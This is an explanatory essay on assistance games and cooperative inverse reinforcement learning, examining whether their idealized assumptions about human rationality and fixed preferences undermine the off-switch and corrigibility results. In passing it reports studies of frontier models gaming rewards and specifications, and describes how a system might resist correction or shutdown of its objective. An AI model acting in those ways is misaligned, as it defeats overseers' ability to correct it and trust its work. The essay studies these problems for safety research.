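# Idealized assumptions in assistance games: starting points to relax, or conditions the safety results depend on?

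## What an assistance game is and what its first models assume

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without knowing at first what that person wants. The two players, a person and an assistant, both receive the same reward, which measures how well things turn out for the person. Only the person knows the reward function, so the assistant has to learn from the person's behaviour what counts as a good outcome. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, published the best-known version in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Provably Beneficial AI*, a later set of slides (Russell, 2019), reduces the approach to three ideas: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from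 human behaviour. The first models also assume a lot about the person, and researchers disagree about whether the safety results would hold without those assumptions.

### The problem of the wrong objective

Most AI systems pursue an objective that a designer has written down, or a proxy for it. This causes trouble when the objective is wrong and the system is good at pursuing it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. It also cites King Midas and a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

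The vacuum robot fails even though nothing in it has broken. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes this kind of failure from ordinary failures, where a system does its task badly and better engineering would help. A recommendation system that promotes extremist content because that content keeps people clicking is doing its task well. He argues that more capability makes this kind of failure worse, because people deploy capable systems where they can do more harm and those systems are better at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

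Language models show the same gap. Rogero points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that training rewards proxies, such as user ratings instead of helpful conversation, or passing unit tests instead of working code. In the eight test environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), every frontier model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring, and reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate by between 32% and 170% in four pairs of open-source models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave each task a score the model could see and a hidden score for what the researchers wanted, and found frontier models doing well on the visible score while failing the hidden one. But by December 2026, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley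 in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

A wrong objective would matter less if people could always correct it afterwards. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why a capable system might not let them. Suppose a system maximizes some function U, and its programmers notice that they should have given it a different function, U*. A future in which the system pursues U* scores poorly on U, so the system has a reason to prevent the change, even if it understands that the programmers meant U* all along.

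### From hidden goals to CIRL

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to have a machine infer an objective instead of having a person write one. An algorithm watches someone act, assumes that the actions are good ones, and works out which reward function would explain them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using IRL directly. The first is that a robot that copied the reward function of a person who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot maximize the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the robot only watches and that the person does her task efficiently, so it doesn't allow for her to explain, demonstrate slowly or answer a question.

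*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already modelled a machine that helps someone whose goal it cannot see. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which a decision-maker sees the state of the world, picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. In the hidden-goal version, the person picks a goal, such as a folder to open on a computer, from a finite list at the start of an episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The person and the assistant take turns. The assistant sees every state and action but never the goal, and it tries to maximize the person's reward. The model takes the person's policy as given. This policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state under each goal, and it "need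 not be optimal in any sense".

CIRL makes the person a second player, who chooses her policy by considering how the assistant will respond. Its definition has seven parts. The right-hand column gives their values in the paper's example, where the two players make office supplies.

| Part | What it is | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Everything about the world that matters to the game | Paperclips and staples owned so far, and the round |
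| Actions, Aᴴ and Aᴿ | One set for the person, one for the assistant | Person: 2 items in any mix. Assistant: 90 of one kind, or 50 of each |
| Transitions, T | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Reward parameter, θ | A fixed quantity, drawn from a set Θ, that only the person observes | A number from 0 to 1, the weight on paperclips |
| Shared reward, R | The score both players receive, given state, actions and θ | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
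| Prior, P₀ | The distribution of starting states and θ, known to both players | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| Discount factor, γ | How much later reward counts, from 0 to 1 | 1, since the example simply adds up the items |

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. A pair of policies is optimal if it maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ). An optimal pair does as well as the two players could if they agreed on a joint plan before the person learned θ.

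Since θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not, the players need only a summary of the history of play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's current belief about θ. The game can therefore be solved as a partially observable Markov decision process, a one-player problem in which part of the state is hidden. Such problems are hard, but exponentially easier than the general two-player problem with private information.

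In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell calls CIRL the base case of assistance games, and the wider term now covers models that depart from it. In the online assistance game of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the preference parameter can differ from round to round, in a sequence fixed before play starts, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still uses CIRL's seven parts and changes only the timing, so that the person moves first at each step.

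### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies game lasts two rounds. The person produces while the assistant watches, then the assistant produces alone. In this example θ is 0.52, so the person likes paperclips slightly more than staples.

Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, one of each is worth 1.00, and two staples are worth 0.96. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips. An assistant that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is above 0.5. It started with all values equally likely, so its belief is now spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, with a mean of 0.75. Since it will get no further evidence, its best policy is to act as though θ were equal to that mean. At 0.75, ninety paperclips would be worth 67.5 and the even mix 50, so the assistant makes ninety paperclips. Together they make 92, which are worth 47.84 at the true θ.

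Now suppose she makes one of each. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn. The assistant, still expecting her to act as if she were alone, concludes that she is completely indifferent between the two kinds and puts θ at exactly 0.5. At that value, ninety of one kind would be worth 45 and fifty of each would be worth 50, so it makes fifty of each. The total is 51 of each, worth 51. The assistant's estimate of θ is slightly off, but she is 3.16 better off overall than if she had made what she liked best.

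Hadfield-Menell works out when such teaching is worthwhile. The person is in effect choosing between 92 paperclips, 92 staples and 51 of each. Ninety-two paperclips are better than the mix only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, 92 staples are better only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between those values she does best to make one of each, whereas a person acting as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. When an assistant that knows she teaches in this way sees one of each, it spreads its belief about θ over the interval between the two thresholds. The mean is still 0.5, so its reply does not change, and each player's policy is a best response to the other's. Russell uses the mirror image of the case, with θ at 0.49, where teaching yields a value of 51.00, compared with 46.92 for 92 staples.

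The effect also appeared in a larger simulated task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated person steer a robot across a grid while the robot inferred where the rewards lay, and then had the robot act on its own from a random starting point. A person acting as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid, while a person trying to teach visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 random reward parameters, teaching cut the robot's regret, the reward it lost by not knowing θ, from 11.3 to 0.2 when three features determined the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did.

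### The off-switch model and the list of assumptions

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, uses a much smaller model to study shutdown. The assistant considers a single action, which is worth Uₐ to the person. The person knows Uₐ, which takes the place of θ, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can act without asking, for a payoff of Uₐ, or switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it (Uₐ) or switches the assistant off (0). This third option is called deference, and the paper proves that an assistant facing a rational person never does worse by choosing it.

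The two models make eight assumptions in total. The first six come from CIRL and also apply to the off-switch game, which adds the last two.

1. The reward is fixed. θ takes one value at the start and keeps it, whatever the person goes through and whatever the assistant does.
2. The person knows the reward. She observes θ before her first move. She need not be able to write it down, and the off-switch paper supposes that she cannot, but she can consult it whenever she has to choose.
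3. The person acts well on the reward. CIRL's definition lets her follow any policy at all, and this assumption comes in with the solution, since an optimal pair of policies has her choosing the best action given θ and the assistant's likely reply. In the simplest off-switch game she lets the action go ahead exactly when Uₐ is zero or more.
4. The assistant has a correct human model and a correct prior. To learn from an action it must know how probable that action would be under each θ, and those probabilities have to match the person's real policy. Its prior must be the distribution that θ really comes from, and the true reward must be among the candidates.
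5. The payoff is shared. The assistant has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the economics of employment, where the worker brings private desires to the job. In CIRL every conflict comes from what the assistant does not know.
6. Both players observe everything except θ. They see the state of the world and each other's actions. Fern and colleagues made the same assumption about the world state, "for simplicity", and thought it easy to drop.
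7. There is a single round. The assistant makes one proposal, the person gives one answer and the game ends. That answer is also the only evidence about Uₐ that the assistant can ever get.
8. Feedback is free. The action is worth the same whether the assistant carries it out at once or after approval, and the person spends nothing on deciding.

### Noisy rationality, misspecification and corrigibility

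A weaker form of the third assumption is that the person is noisily rational, also called Boltzmann rational, which means that the better an option is, the more likely she is to choose it. In the usual formula, the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a; θ)), where Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1.

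In the office-supplies game, suppose β = 50 and the value of each of the person's options depends only on her own output. When θ is 0.52, the three options are nearly equal in value, and she makes two paperclips about 87% of the time, one of each about 12% and two staples about 2%. When θ is 0.9, the differences in value are twenty times larger, and she makes two paperclips practically every time.

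Hadfield-Menell and colleagues invert β in the off-switch game, so that higher values mean more noise and β = 0 means perfect rationality. The person allows an action worth Uₐ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Uₐ/β)). With β = 1, she would allow an action worth −1 about 27% of the time and one worth −5 less than 1% of the time. Not every noisy human model makes worse mistakes less likely. In Carey's (2017) *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the assistant assumes that the person picks the best action except for a small fixed fraction of the time, when she picks completely at random. She is then as likely to choose a disastrous action by mistake as a slightly bad one.

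Misspecification violates the fourth assumption, and more data will not fix it. An assistant that begins the office-supplies game with every θ equally likely is only ignorant of the person's taste, and evidence can lead it to the true θ, which is among the values it considers. But if the person also cares how much steel the assistant uses up, no θ between 0 and 1 represents that preference, and nothing she does can lead the assistant to believe she has it. The assistant updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each possibility's prior probability by how well it predicts the evidence, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there. Carey studies an error of this kind, in which a programmer gets a sign wrong in the reward function and the assistant's beliefs do not converge on the truth. An error in the human model can be just as lasting, because the assistant keeps learning but misinterprets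 each action it learns from.

A system with the wrong objective would seem to lack corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum criteria. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tell the programmers. And it must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must also be corrigible.

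Deference is a narrower idea than corrigibility, and the off-switch game has no move for repairing a broken switch or building a successor. Some authors use "corrigible" more loosely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an assistant corrigible if the person always has some action that will steer it to her true goal, whatever it believed beforehand. Their test case is a block-building task with no off switch.

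## What proponents say the simple models are for

The eight assumptions do not describe real people, as the researchers who introduced them acknowledge. In slides from January 2017, Russell calls humans "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous" and lists this among the reasons for working hard. How much a false assumption matters depends on what proponents want the model to establish, and they make claims at six levels.

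| Level | Example of a claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A capable machine with a fixed objective is dangerous, because people will get the objective wrong | A reliable way to write correct objectives, or to correct such machines later |
| Principles | Machines should serve human preferences, start out uncertain about them and learn from behaviour | A safer design, or proof that people lack preferences of the kind required |
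| Class of assistance games | A game with a shared, partly hidden reward can represent the problem of helping someone | Some important part of helping that no such game can represent |
| CIRL | One person who knows a fixed θ and one assistant make a useful starting model | Conclusions that mislead researchers about richer cases |
| Theorem | If the person is rational, the assistant never loses by deferring | An error in the proof |
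| Algorithm | This procedure finds a good pair of policies | Tasks where it is too slow or does badly |

An objection can succeed at one level without refuting the claims at the others. For example, people's preferences change over a lifetime, so CIRL misdescribes anyone whom an assistant serves for long enough. This does not make fixed objectives any safer or falsify a theorem about an unchanging θ. It does weaken the theorem as evidence for the principles, because the principles are meant for real people and the theorem covers only people whose preferences do not change.

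### Russell's diagnosis and his three principles

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers, argues mainly for the diagnosis and the principles. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that this model is a mistake for machines that act in the real world, where nobody can specify human objectives completely and correctly. He keeps it as a special case for tasks such as artificial puzzles and games, where people can specify the objective that way.

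Large language models do not quite fit this diagnosis because, as Russell (2024) acknowledges in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, they do not optimize a fixed objective. He worries instead that a system that learns to imitate people is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them on its own account, as when a chatbot tries to persuade a user to marry it. This is a larger version of the flaw that the CIRL paper found in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the robot ends up wanting coffee for itself.

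*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, responds to the diagnosis by presenting the three ideas from his slides as principles. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell restates the principles in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

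Both "preferences" and "behaviour" have a wide meaning here. The preferences are among lotteries whose prizes are complete futures, so they can include a wish not to become dependent on machines. In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell imagines a machine that refuses to tie someone's shoelaces, as a parent does at some point with a child. Behaviour includes inaction, commands, permissions, artifacts and social institutions as well as ordinary choices. Russell calls the second principle, that the machine is uncertain about people's preferences, "not so much a principle". *If We Succeed* explains that the machine is bound to be uncertain because the preferences are in people and not in the machine.

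Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the machine can learn more about it. Otherwise, the machine can average all the candidate objectives and optimize the result, as in the standard model. In the office-supplies game, an assistant that had to produce without any evidence would treat θ as 0.5 and make fifty of each item, worth 50 whatever θ is. If it could learn θ first, it would make ninety paperclips when θ was above 5/9, ninety staples when θ was below 4/9 and fifty of each in between, for an average of about 67.8. The extra 17.8 is the value of the information, and it gives the assistant a reason to watch and ask. Russell therefore considers the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running to be the main difference between his model and the standard one.

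The three principles presuppose that people have preferences and that behaviour is evidence of them. They don't require preferences to stay the same, or people to know their preferences and act on them well. Criticism of the fixed reward or the rational person therefore counts against the principles only if it also shows that people lack preferences or that behaviour isn't evidence of them.

Russell also defends the wider class of assistance games as flexible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists ways to elaborate the basic model: the person may be imperfectly rational, she may not know her own preferences, and there may be several people. It cites a published model for each. But relaxing an assumption in the model does not guarantee that the safety result still holds. Russell's example for imperfect rationality is the off-switch paper, in which a noisily rational person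 can be so error-prone that the assistant does better by acting without asking her. Russell lists changing preferences as an open problem rather than an elaboration, along with the incentive a machine might have to change people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

### The simplest games as analytical tools

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain what kind of model it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. Real prisoners have lawyers and families, but the model omits them to isolate a conflict between individual and joint interest that also occurs in arms races and overfishing. The off-switch game similarly stands in for situations with many people, many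 machines, long interactions, deception and even physical coercion. The paper suggests that, at the extreme, the game's two players could represent the whole human race and all AI systems.

"The Off-Switch Game" aims for the simplest model that would still give "qualitative results that we expect to generalize". It expresses the belief that one insight will carry over, namely that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions. It leaves several complications to future work: a cost to the assistant for disabling the off switch, more options for the assistant, a person who is unsure what the assistant plans to do, and a second person. But it calls it crucial that the person decides according to what each outcome is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, the assistant would gain nothing by waiting for her.

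The Prisoner's Dilemma is a well-known example of a result that changes when a simplifying assumption is dropped. Betrayal is the only rational choice in a single round, but cooperation can also be rational if the same two players keep meeting with no known last round. A critic can therefore accept the comparison with the off-switch game and still ask whether deference would remain rational if that game were changed in a similar way.

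Hadfield-Menell claims less for the models than Russell does. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he describes assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool. A researcher writes down a situation, with assumptions about the environment and the goals the person might have, and works out how well the person and the assistant would do with a given pair of strategies. CIRL is the simplest base case, a Markov decision process changed only as much as needed to add a second player. He says the game people are really playing with AI is different and involves many people, rewards that change over time and much hidden information.

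A designer cannot choose the person's strategy. Biology, training and upbringing limit how people act and how much they can communicate about their goals, and a good assistant has to cope with those limits. Hadfield-Menell also denies that designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would do much to reduce existential risk, partly because current inference methods could not track the necessary uncertainty. He thinks the theory can identify designs that are likely to fail and targets to aim for, but does not directly show how to reach those targets.

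He expects more benefit in the near term. Recommendation systems optimize for shallow measures of value because their designers can measure those, and he thinks work on assistance games could help a company such as Facebook give its system richer goals. This work would also include continuing oversight in the mathematics. Academic researchers often collect training data, stop, and run a test, whereas companies keep adjusting deployed models as their goals and the world change.

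Hadfield-Menell's thesis supports this account, since he uses formal models there to find failures as well as successes. In one model, an assistant that doesn't account for something the person cares about has a positive probability of taking suboptimal actions indefinitely. In another, the assistant helps someone who is still learning which of several options is best. If she uses her choices purely as signals, the pair can learn as well as possible when the assistant interprets them correctly, but can do arbitrarily badly when it misinterprets them. Hadfield-Menell would have had little reason to publish these results if he considered the optimal pair of policies a finished design.

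Rohin Shah, who worked on assistance games at Berkeley, takes a similar view of the CIRL paper. He values it for stating the problem of assistance for decisions made over time. He sees the paper's algorithm and its results on teaching as examples of what the formalism allows. He finds them interesting but not central to AI alignment, and he thinks most researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI would agree.

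Shah has also called assistance games "math poetry about what we want", comparing them with the "English poetry" of coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Neither describes how to build the system. He argues that an assistant with exactly the right human model and the right set of possible rewards would do many of the good things that a corrigible system does, but nobody knows how to specify the model or the rewards. In an exchange with the researcher Alex Flint, he granted that running CIRL literally would fail, most obviously because people change. He does not work on such algorithms, because he expects advanced AI to come from deep learning, but he defends the class of assistance games as a description of the target.

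### "Provably beneficial"

Russell's public language is stronger. He calls the aim of the research "provably beneficial" AI, and he has used the phrase both for a result he hopes to see and for one he already has. In the 2017 slides, he lists a "desired theorem" that the human is provably better off with the robot, and proposes to move the theoretical framework "gradually towards reality". Slides by Russell (2019) show the off-switch game with two theorems beneath it, that the robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off and that the "robot is provably beneficial". In his September 2020 slides, he repeats the second theorem and promises "the better the AI, the better the outcome!" He doesn't state on any of these slides how rational the person has to be. The theorem in the paper depends on such conditions, though he may have stated them aloud.

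In *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would like researchers to prove eventually. It would start from a machine with specified components, connections to the environment, learning algorithms and internal rewards. It would conclude that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very close in value to the best that any machine with the same physical and computing resources could achieve for humans. The guarantee would have to hold however intelligent the components became. Russell does not ask for optimal behaviour because it is almost certainly impossible to compute, and he settles for high probability because machines that learn can seldom offer more. He says researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world, and he warns that a proof whose axioms are false in the real world is about "an imaginary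 world".

The results Russell cites in his later essays are much weaker than that theorem. According to both *If We Succeed* and the chapter, an assistant that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to humans, under certain assumptions about the bias of its prior and its support, the set of reward functions possible under the prior. This means only that people can expect to be no worse off for having the assistant, whereas the theorem in the book would put them close to the best achievable outcome. Both texts also report that an assistant uncertain about a person's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let itself be switched off. They omit the condition that the person is rational. The off-switch paper proves the result under that condition and finds exceptions for a noisy person.

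Russell's statements since then pair the ambition with caveats. Russell (2023) ends *Safe AI* by calling provably beneficial AI possible and desirable, then adds that much work remains. In the 2024 talk, he presents it as the only option for systems that will exceed human abilities, short of having no computers at all. He describes people being happy with what such assistants do as something to hope for and something "I think under certain assumptions we can prove". He warns of failure modes that appear only when the players cannot observe everything. He also mentions a conjecture, not yet properly formulated or proved at the time, that many assistants serving people at once will not get in one another's way.

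In January 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave Russell a $25,000 award, citing both his theoretical groundwork for provably beneficial AI and his role as a leader in AI safety (AAAI, 2025). The following month he spoke on the subject at Oxford. Cheng, in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, describes provably beneficial systems as ones whose actions "can be bounded and controlled using mathematical guarantees". This property is weaker than the one in the book, since a machine could stay within its bounds and still be of little use.

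In a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell also says that AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He concedes that "safe" is hard to define for AI but fairly easy to define for an aircraft. His 2024 talk suggests a way around this difficulty. Developers would prove that their systems never cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. Such a proof would not need a model of what people want, so producing one would not vindicate the assistance-game theorems.

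Russell gave another interview in the autumn, after tests showed that the model OpenAI had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive and the company scrapped it. The Information ran the interview under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell says that a perfectly aligned machine, one that knows exactly what people want, is unattainable. He regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014 because people take it to mean this. An assistance game assumes that the machine does not know what people want, so his remark is consistent with his second principle, although the headline sounds like a retreat from the whole programme.

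### The charge of overclaiming

Critics say the public case for CIRL is more confident than the results justify. In an online debate with Shah, one critic estimated that CIRL accounts for less than 5% of the conceptual work on alignment, and probably less than 1%, and said *Human Compatible* was far more confident than even 5% would justify. Another objected that 99% of the problem lies in the rule the assistant uses to update its beliefs about what people value, and that CIRL confines this problem to a small part of the model and then ignores it. In CIRL that rule is Bayes' rule applied to a human model, so the objection is that CIRL assumes the part that is hardest to get right.

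Shah replied with a comparison to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. He said that someone who wants to reach the Moon should be excited to discover it, even if 99% of the work still lies ahead. The first critic answered that the rocket equation accounts for much more than 5% of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon. Shah agreed that the update rule is a known problem. He estimated a chance of about 50% that people who seriously tried the approach would conclude that one objection then under discussion had basically doomed it.

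Shah responded to concerns about Russell's confidence by distinguishing the beliefs stated in the book from the way it communicates them. The book describes many unsolved problems, including preferences that change and everyday actions that are only remotely connected to a person's deeper preferences. Russell was also writing for a broad public that does not expect every sentence to be hedged. This is a fair answer about the book, in which Russell states outright how far away its theorem is.

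Adam Gleave, who also studied at Berkeley, has answered a narrower charge, that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors oversold CIRL as a solution to corrigibility. Carey had pointed out conditions, such as an error in the assistant's model, under which the off-switch result fails. As far as Gleave knows, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors never believed that CIRL solved corrigibility under those conditions, and he thinks people have often talked past each other. The off-switch paper supports him. In its introduction, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that the assistant has an incentive to preserve its switch provided the person is "not too irrational", and they conclude only that an appropriate level of uncertainty leads to safer designs.

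Gleave's defence is stronger for the papers, both of which Russell co-wrote, than for the slides. Someone who read only the slide's claim that the robot is provably beneficial would not learn that the theorem assumes a person who always makes the right choice.

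## When a false assumption is harmless and when it is not

The off-switch theorem assumes that a person always makes the right choice, which is false of every real person. That alone does not discredit the theorem, because useful models often have false premises. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, and economists with markets in which no firm can influence prices. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several tests for telling when "it is only a simplifying assumption" is a good defence of a model and when it is an evasion. Their examples come from economics, physics and ecology, so applying the tests to assistance games takes some interpretation.

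### Three things "assume" can mean

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that unrealistic assumptions are not a flaw in a theory. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, he wrote, would have to include the colour of each trader's hair and eyes, and would be useless. He argued that the only way to find out which details matter is to see how well a theory predicts without them. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the early steps of an argument, and later steps should remove it.

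*Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) retells Musgrave's example of an economist who says "assume that the budget is balanced". The assumption that the person in an assistance game is rational can be read in the same three ways.

| Kind | "Assume that the budget is balanced" | "Assume that the person is rational" |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Whether it balances makes no detectable difference to the result | Her mistakes are too small or too rare to change what the assistant should do |
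| Domain | If the budget balances, the result holds | If she chooses correctly, the result holds |
| Heuristic | Suppose for now that it balances, and bring in deficits later | Suppose for now that she chooses correctly, and bring in mistakes later |

Ignoring air resistance is harmless in some calculations but not in others. Someone who drops a steel ball from a table can ignore it because it makes no difference a stopwatch could detect. A feather obeys the same law of free fall only in a vacuum, so for feathers "no air" is a condition the law depends on. An engineer calculating the path of an artillery shell may start without air and add drag later.

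The claim that human mistakes are negligible is empirical, and researchers can check it by measuring how often people approve actions they should have stopped. Whether mistakes are negligible also depends on which effect matters. Mistakes that change the expected reward by a thousandth hardly affect how well the person does on average, but they can determine whether the assistant asks her at all when asking and acting have nearly equal expected reward.

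Treating rationality as a domain restriction protects the theorem from refutation, because the theorem then applies only to rational people. But Musgrave argued that an economic theory becomes less testable and less significant as its domain assumptions become more unrealistic. Everyone sometimes chooses wrongly, so a guarantee limited to people who never do applies to nobody. Treating rationality as a heuristic assumption, to be relaxed later, is more promising, but researchers then have to add human mistakes to the model and check whether the assistant still has a reason to defer.

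An assumption can also change from one kind to another without anyone noticing. Newton at first treated the planets' pull on one another as too small to matter. Once astronomers had better observations, his assumption remained only as a first step towards a theory of how the planets disturb each other's orbits. The off-switch theorem's assumption that the person is rational was changed less carefully. The paper treats it as a first step, but Russell's slides omit it, as if human mistakes were negligible.

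Musgrave's list may be incomplete. The philosopher Uskali Mäki holds that some false assumptions are meant to be permanent because they isolate a single cause. His example is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's model of farming around a city, which assumes uniform soil and climate and leaves out rivers, mountains and other cities. Readers can learn from the model how distance from the market shapes land use without adding those details. The off-switch game could work the same way. It isolates one reason for an assistant to wait, which is that the person knows something the assistant does not. This reason can be real even where other influences outweigh it.

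Mäki also warns against leaving out a part that the system cannot work without, such as the heart in a model of the human body. Critics of assistance games can argue that human error is such a part. Rivers interfere with a pattern of land use that distance would otherwise produce, but a person's errors are in the signal the assistant learns from.

A true conclusion does not show that the assumptions behind it are true. The economist Tony Lawson points out that "all polar bears are white" follows from "all polar bears eat snow" and "all snow-eaters are white", but that we learn nothing about polar bears from the derivation. Even if AI systems turned out to accept being switched off, this would support the off-switch game only if they accepted it for the reason in the game, and not because their developers had trained them to comply.

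### Whether the conclusion survives a change of assumption

The ecologist Richard Levins thought a simplification could be legitimate for one question and illegitimate for another. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966), he recalls that the founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew environments change. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. For that purpose, a selective advantage that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has an effect between those of the two constant values, so including the variation would only have complicated the mathematics. By the 1960s, biologists wanted to know how species adapt to varied environments, and assuming a constant environment would have removed the variation they were studying.

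The harm from assuming a fixed reward parameter, θ, also depends on the question being studied. The assumption does little harm in a study of whether an assistant should ask before it books a flight this afternoon, but a study of whether an assistant will change what people want can't use it, because a fixed θ rules out any such change.

Levins tests whether a result depends on its simplifications by comparing several models that share one central assumption and differ in the rest. If they all lead to similar results, he has a robust theorem: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He derives it from a model with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that includes a simple system of genetic inheritance.

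His example of a fragile theorem is the claim that populations which can grow faster have a smaller average size. It follows from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the size of the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. Levins traces the result to an unintended effect of how r is defined, which is that a high r also speeds up the crash when the population exceeds K. If predators remove a fixed fraction p of the population, the equation gains a term −px and the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r and so reverses the theorem. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

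Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, review later philosophical work on this method. The mildest test changes only the numbers in a model. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, members of two groups on a checkerboard end up in homogeneous neighbourhoods even when each wants only a third of their neighbours to be from their own group. A researcher can check whether this still happens on a larger board. A structural test removes, adds or replaces an assumption. A representational test rebuilds the model in a different kind of mathematics. For example, the Volterra principle, that a poison which kills both predators and prey raises the proportion of prey, originally came from equations about whole populations. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, obtained it again from simulations of individual animals.

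The office-supplies game offers a small test of the first sort. A person who slightly preferred paperclips, with θ at 0.52, did best to make one paperclip and one staple, because this led the assistant to make fifty of each. Suppose the assistant can make only forty-six of each. Teaching the assistant by making one of each now yields 47, and making two paperclips yields 47.84, so she should stop teaching. Someone with θ at 0.505 should still teach, for 47 against 46.46. If the assistant can make only forty-four of each, it will make ninety of one kind even when it believes she is indifferent, and nobody gains by teaching. Over a range of numbers, a person can benefit from acting differently when an assistant is watching, but the small change from fifty to forty-six is enough to reverse the advice to the person with θ at 0.52.

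Hadfield-Menell and colleagues carried out a structural test of their own theorem by replacing the rational person with a noisy one, and found cases in which deferring was no longer best. Houkes and colleagues consider such negative results valuable because they show which assumptions make the difference. They also separate substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. CIRL has both. The assumption that the person knows more about θ than the assistant does is substantial. The assumption that the players see everything else is partly for tractability, since it lets researchers solve the game as a one-player problem. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright worries about economic models whose results depend mostly on assumptions made for the sake of the derivation, and counts about sixteen assumptions in one model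 of how unemployed workers lose their skills. Results that depend on such assumptions may hold nowhere outside the model.

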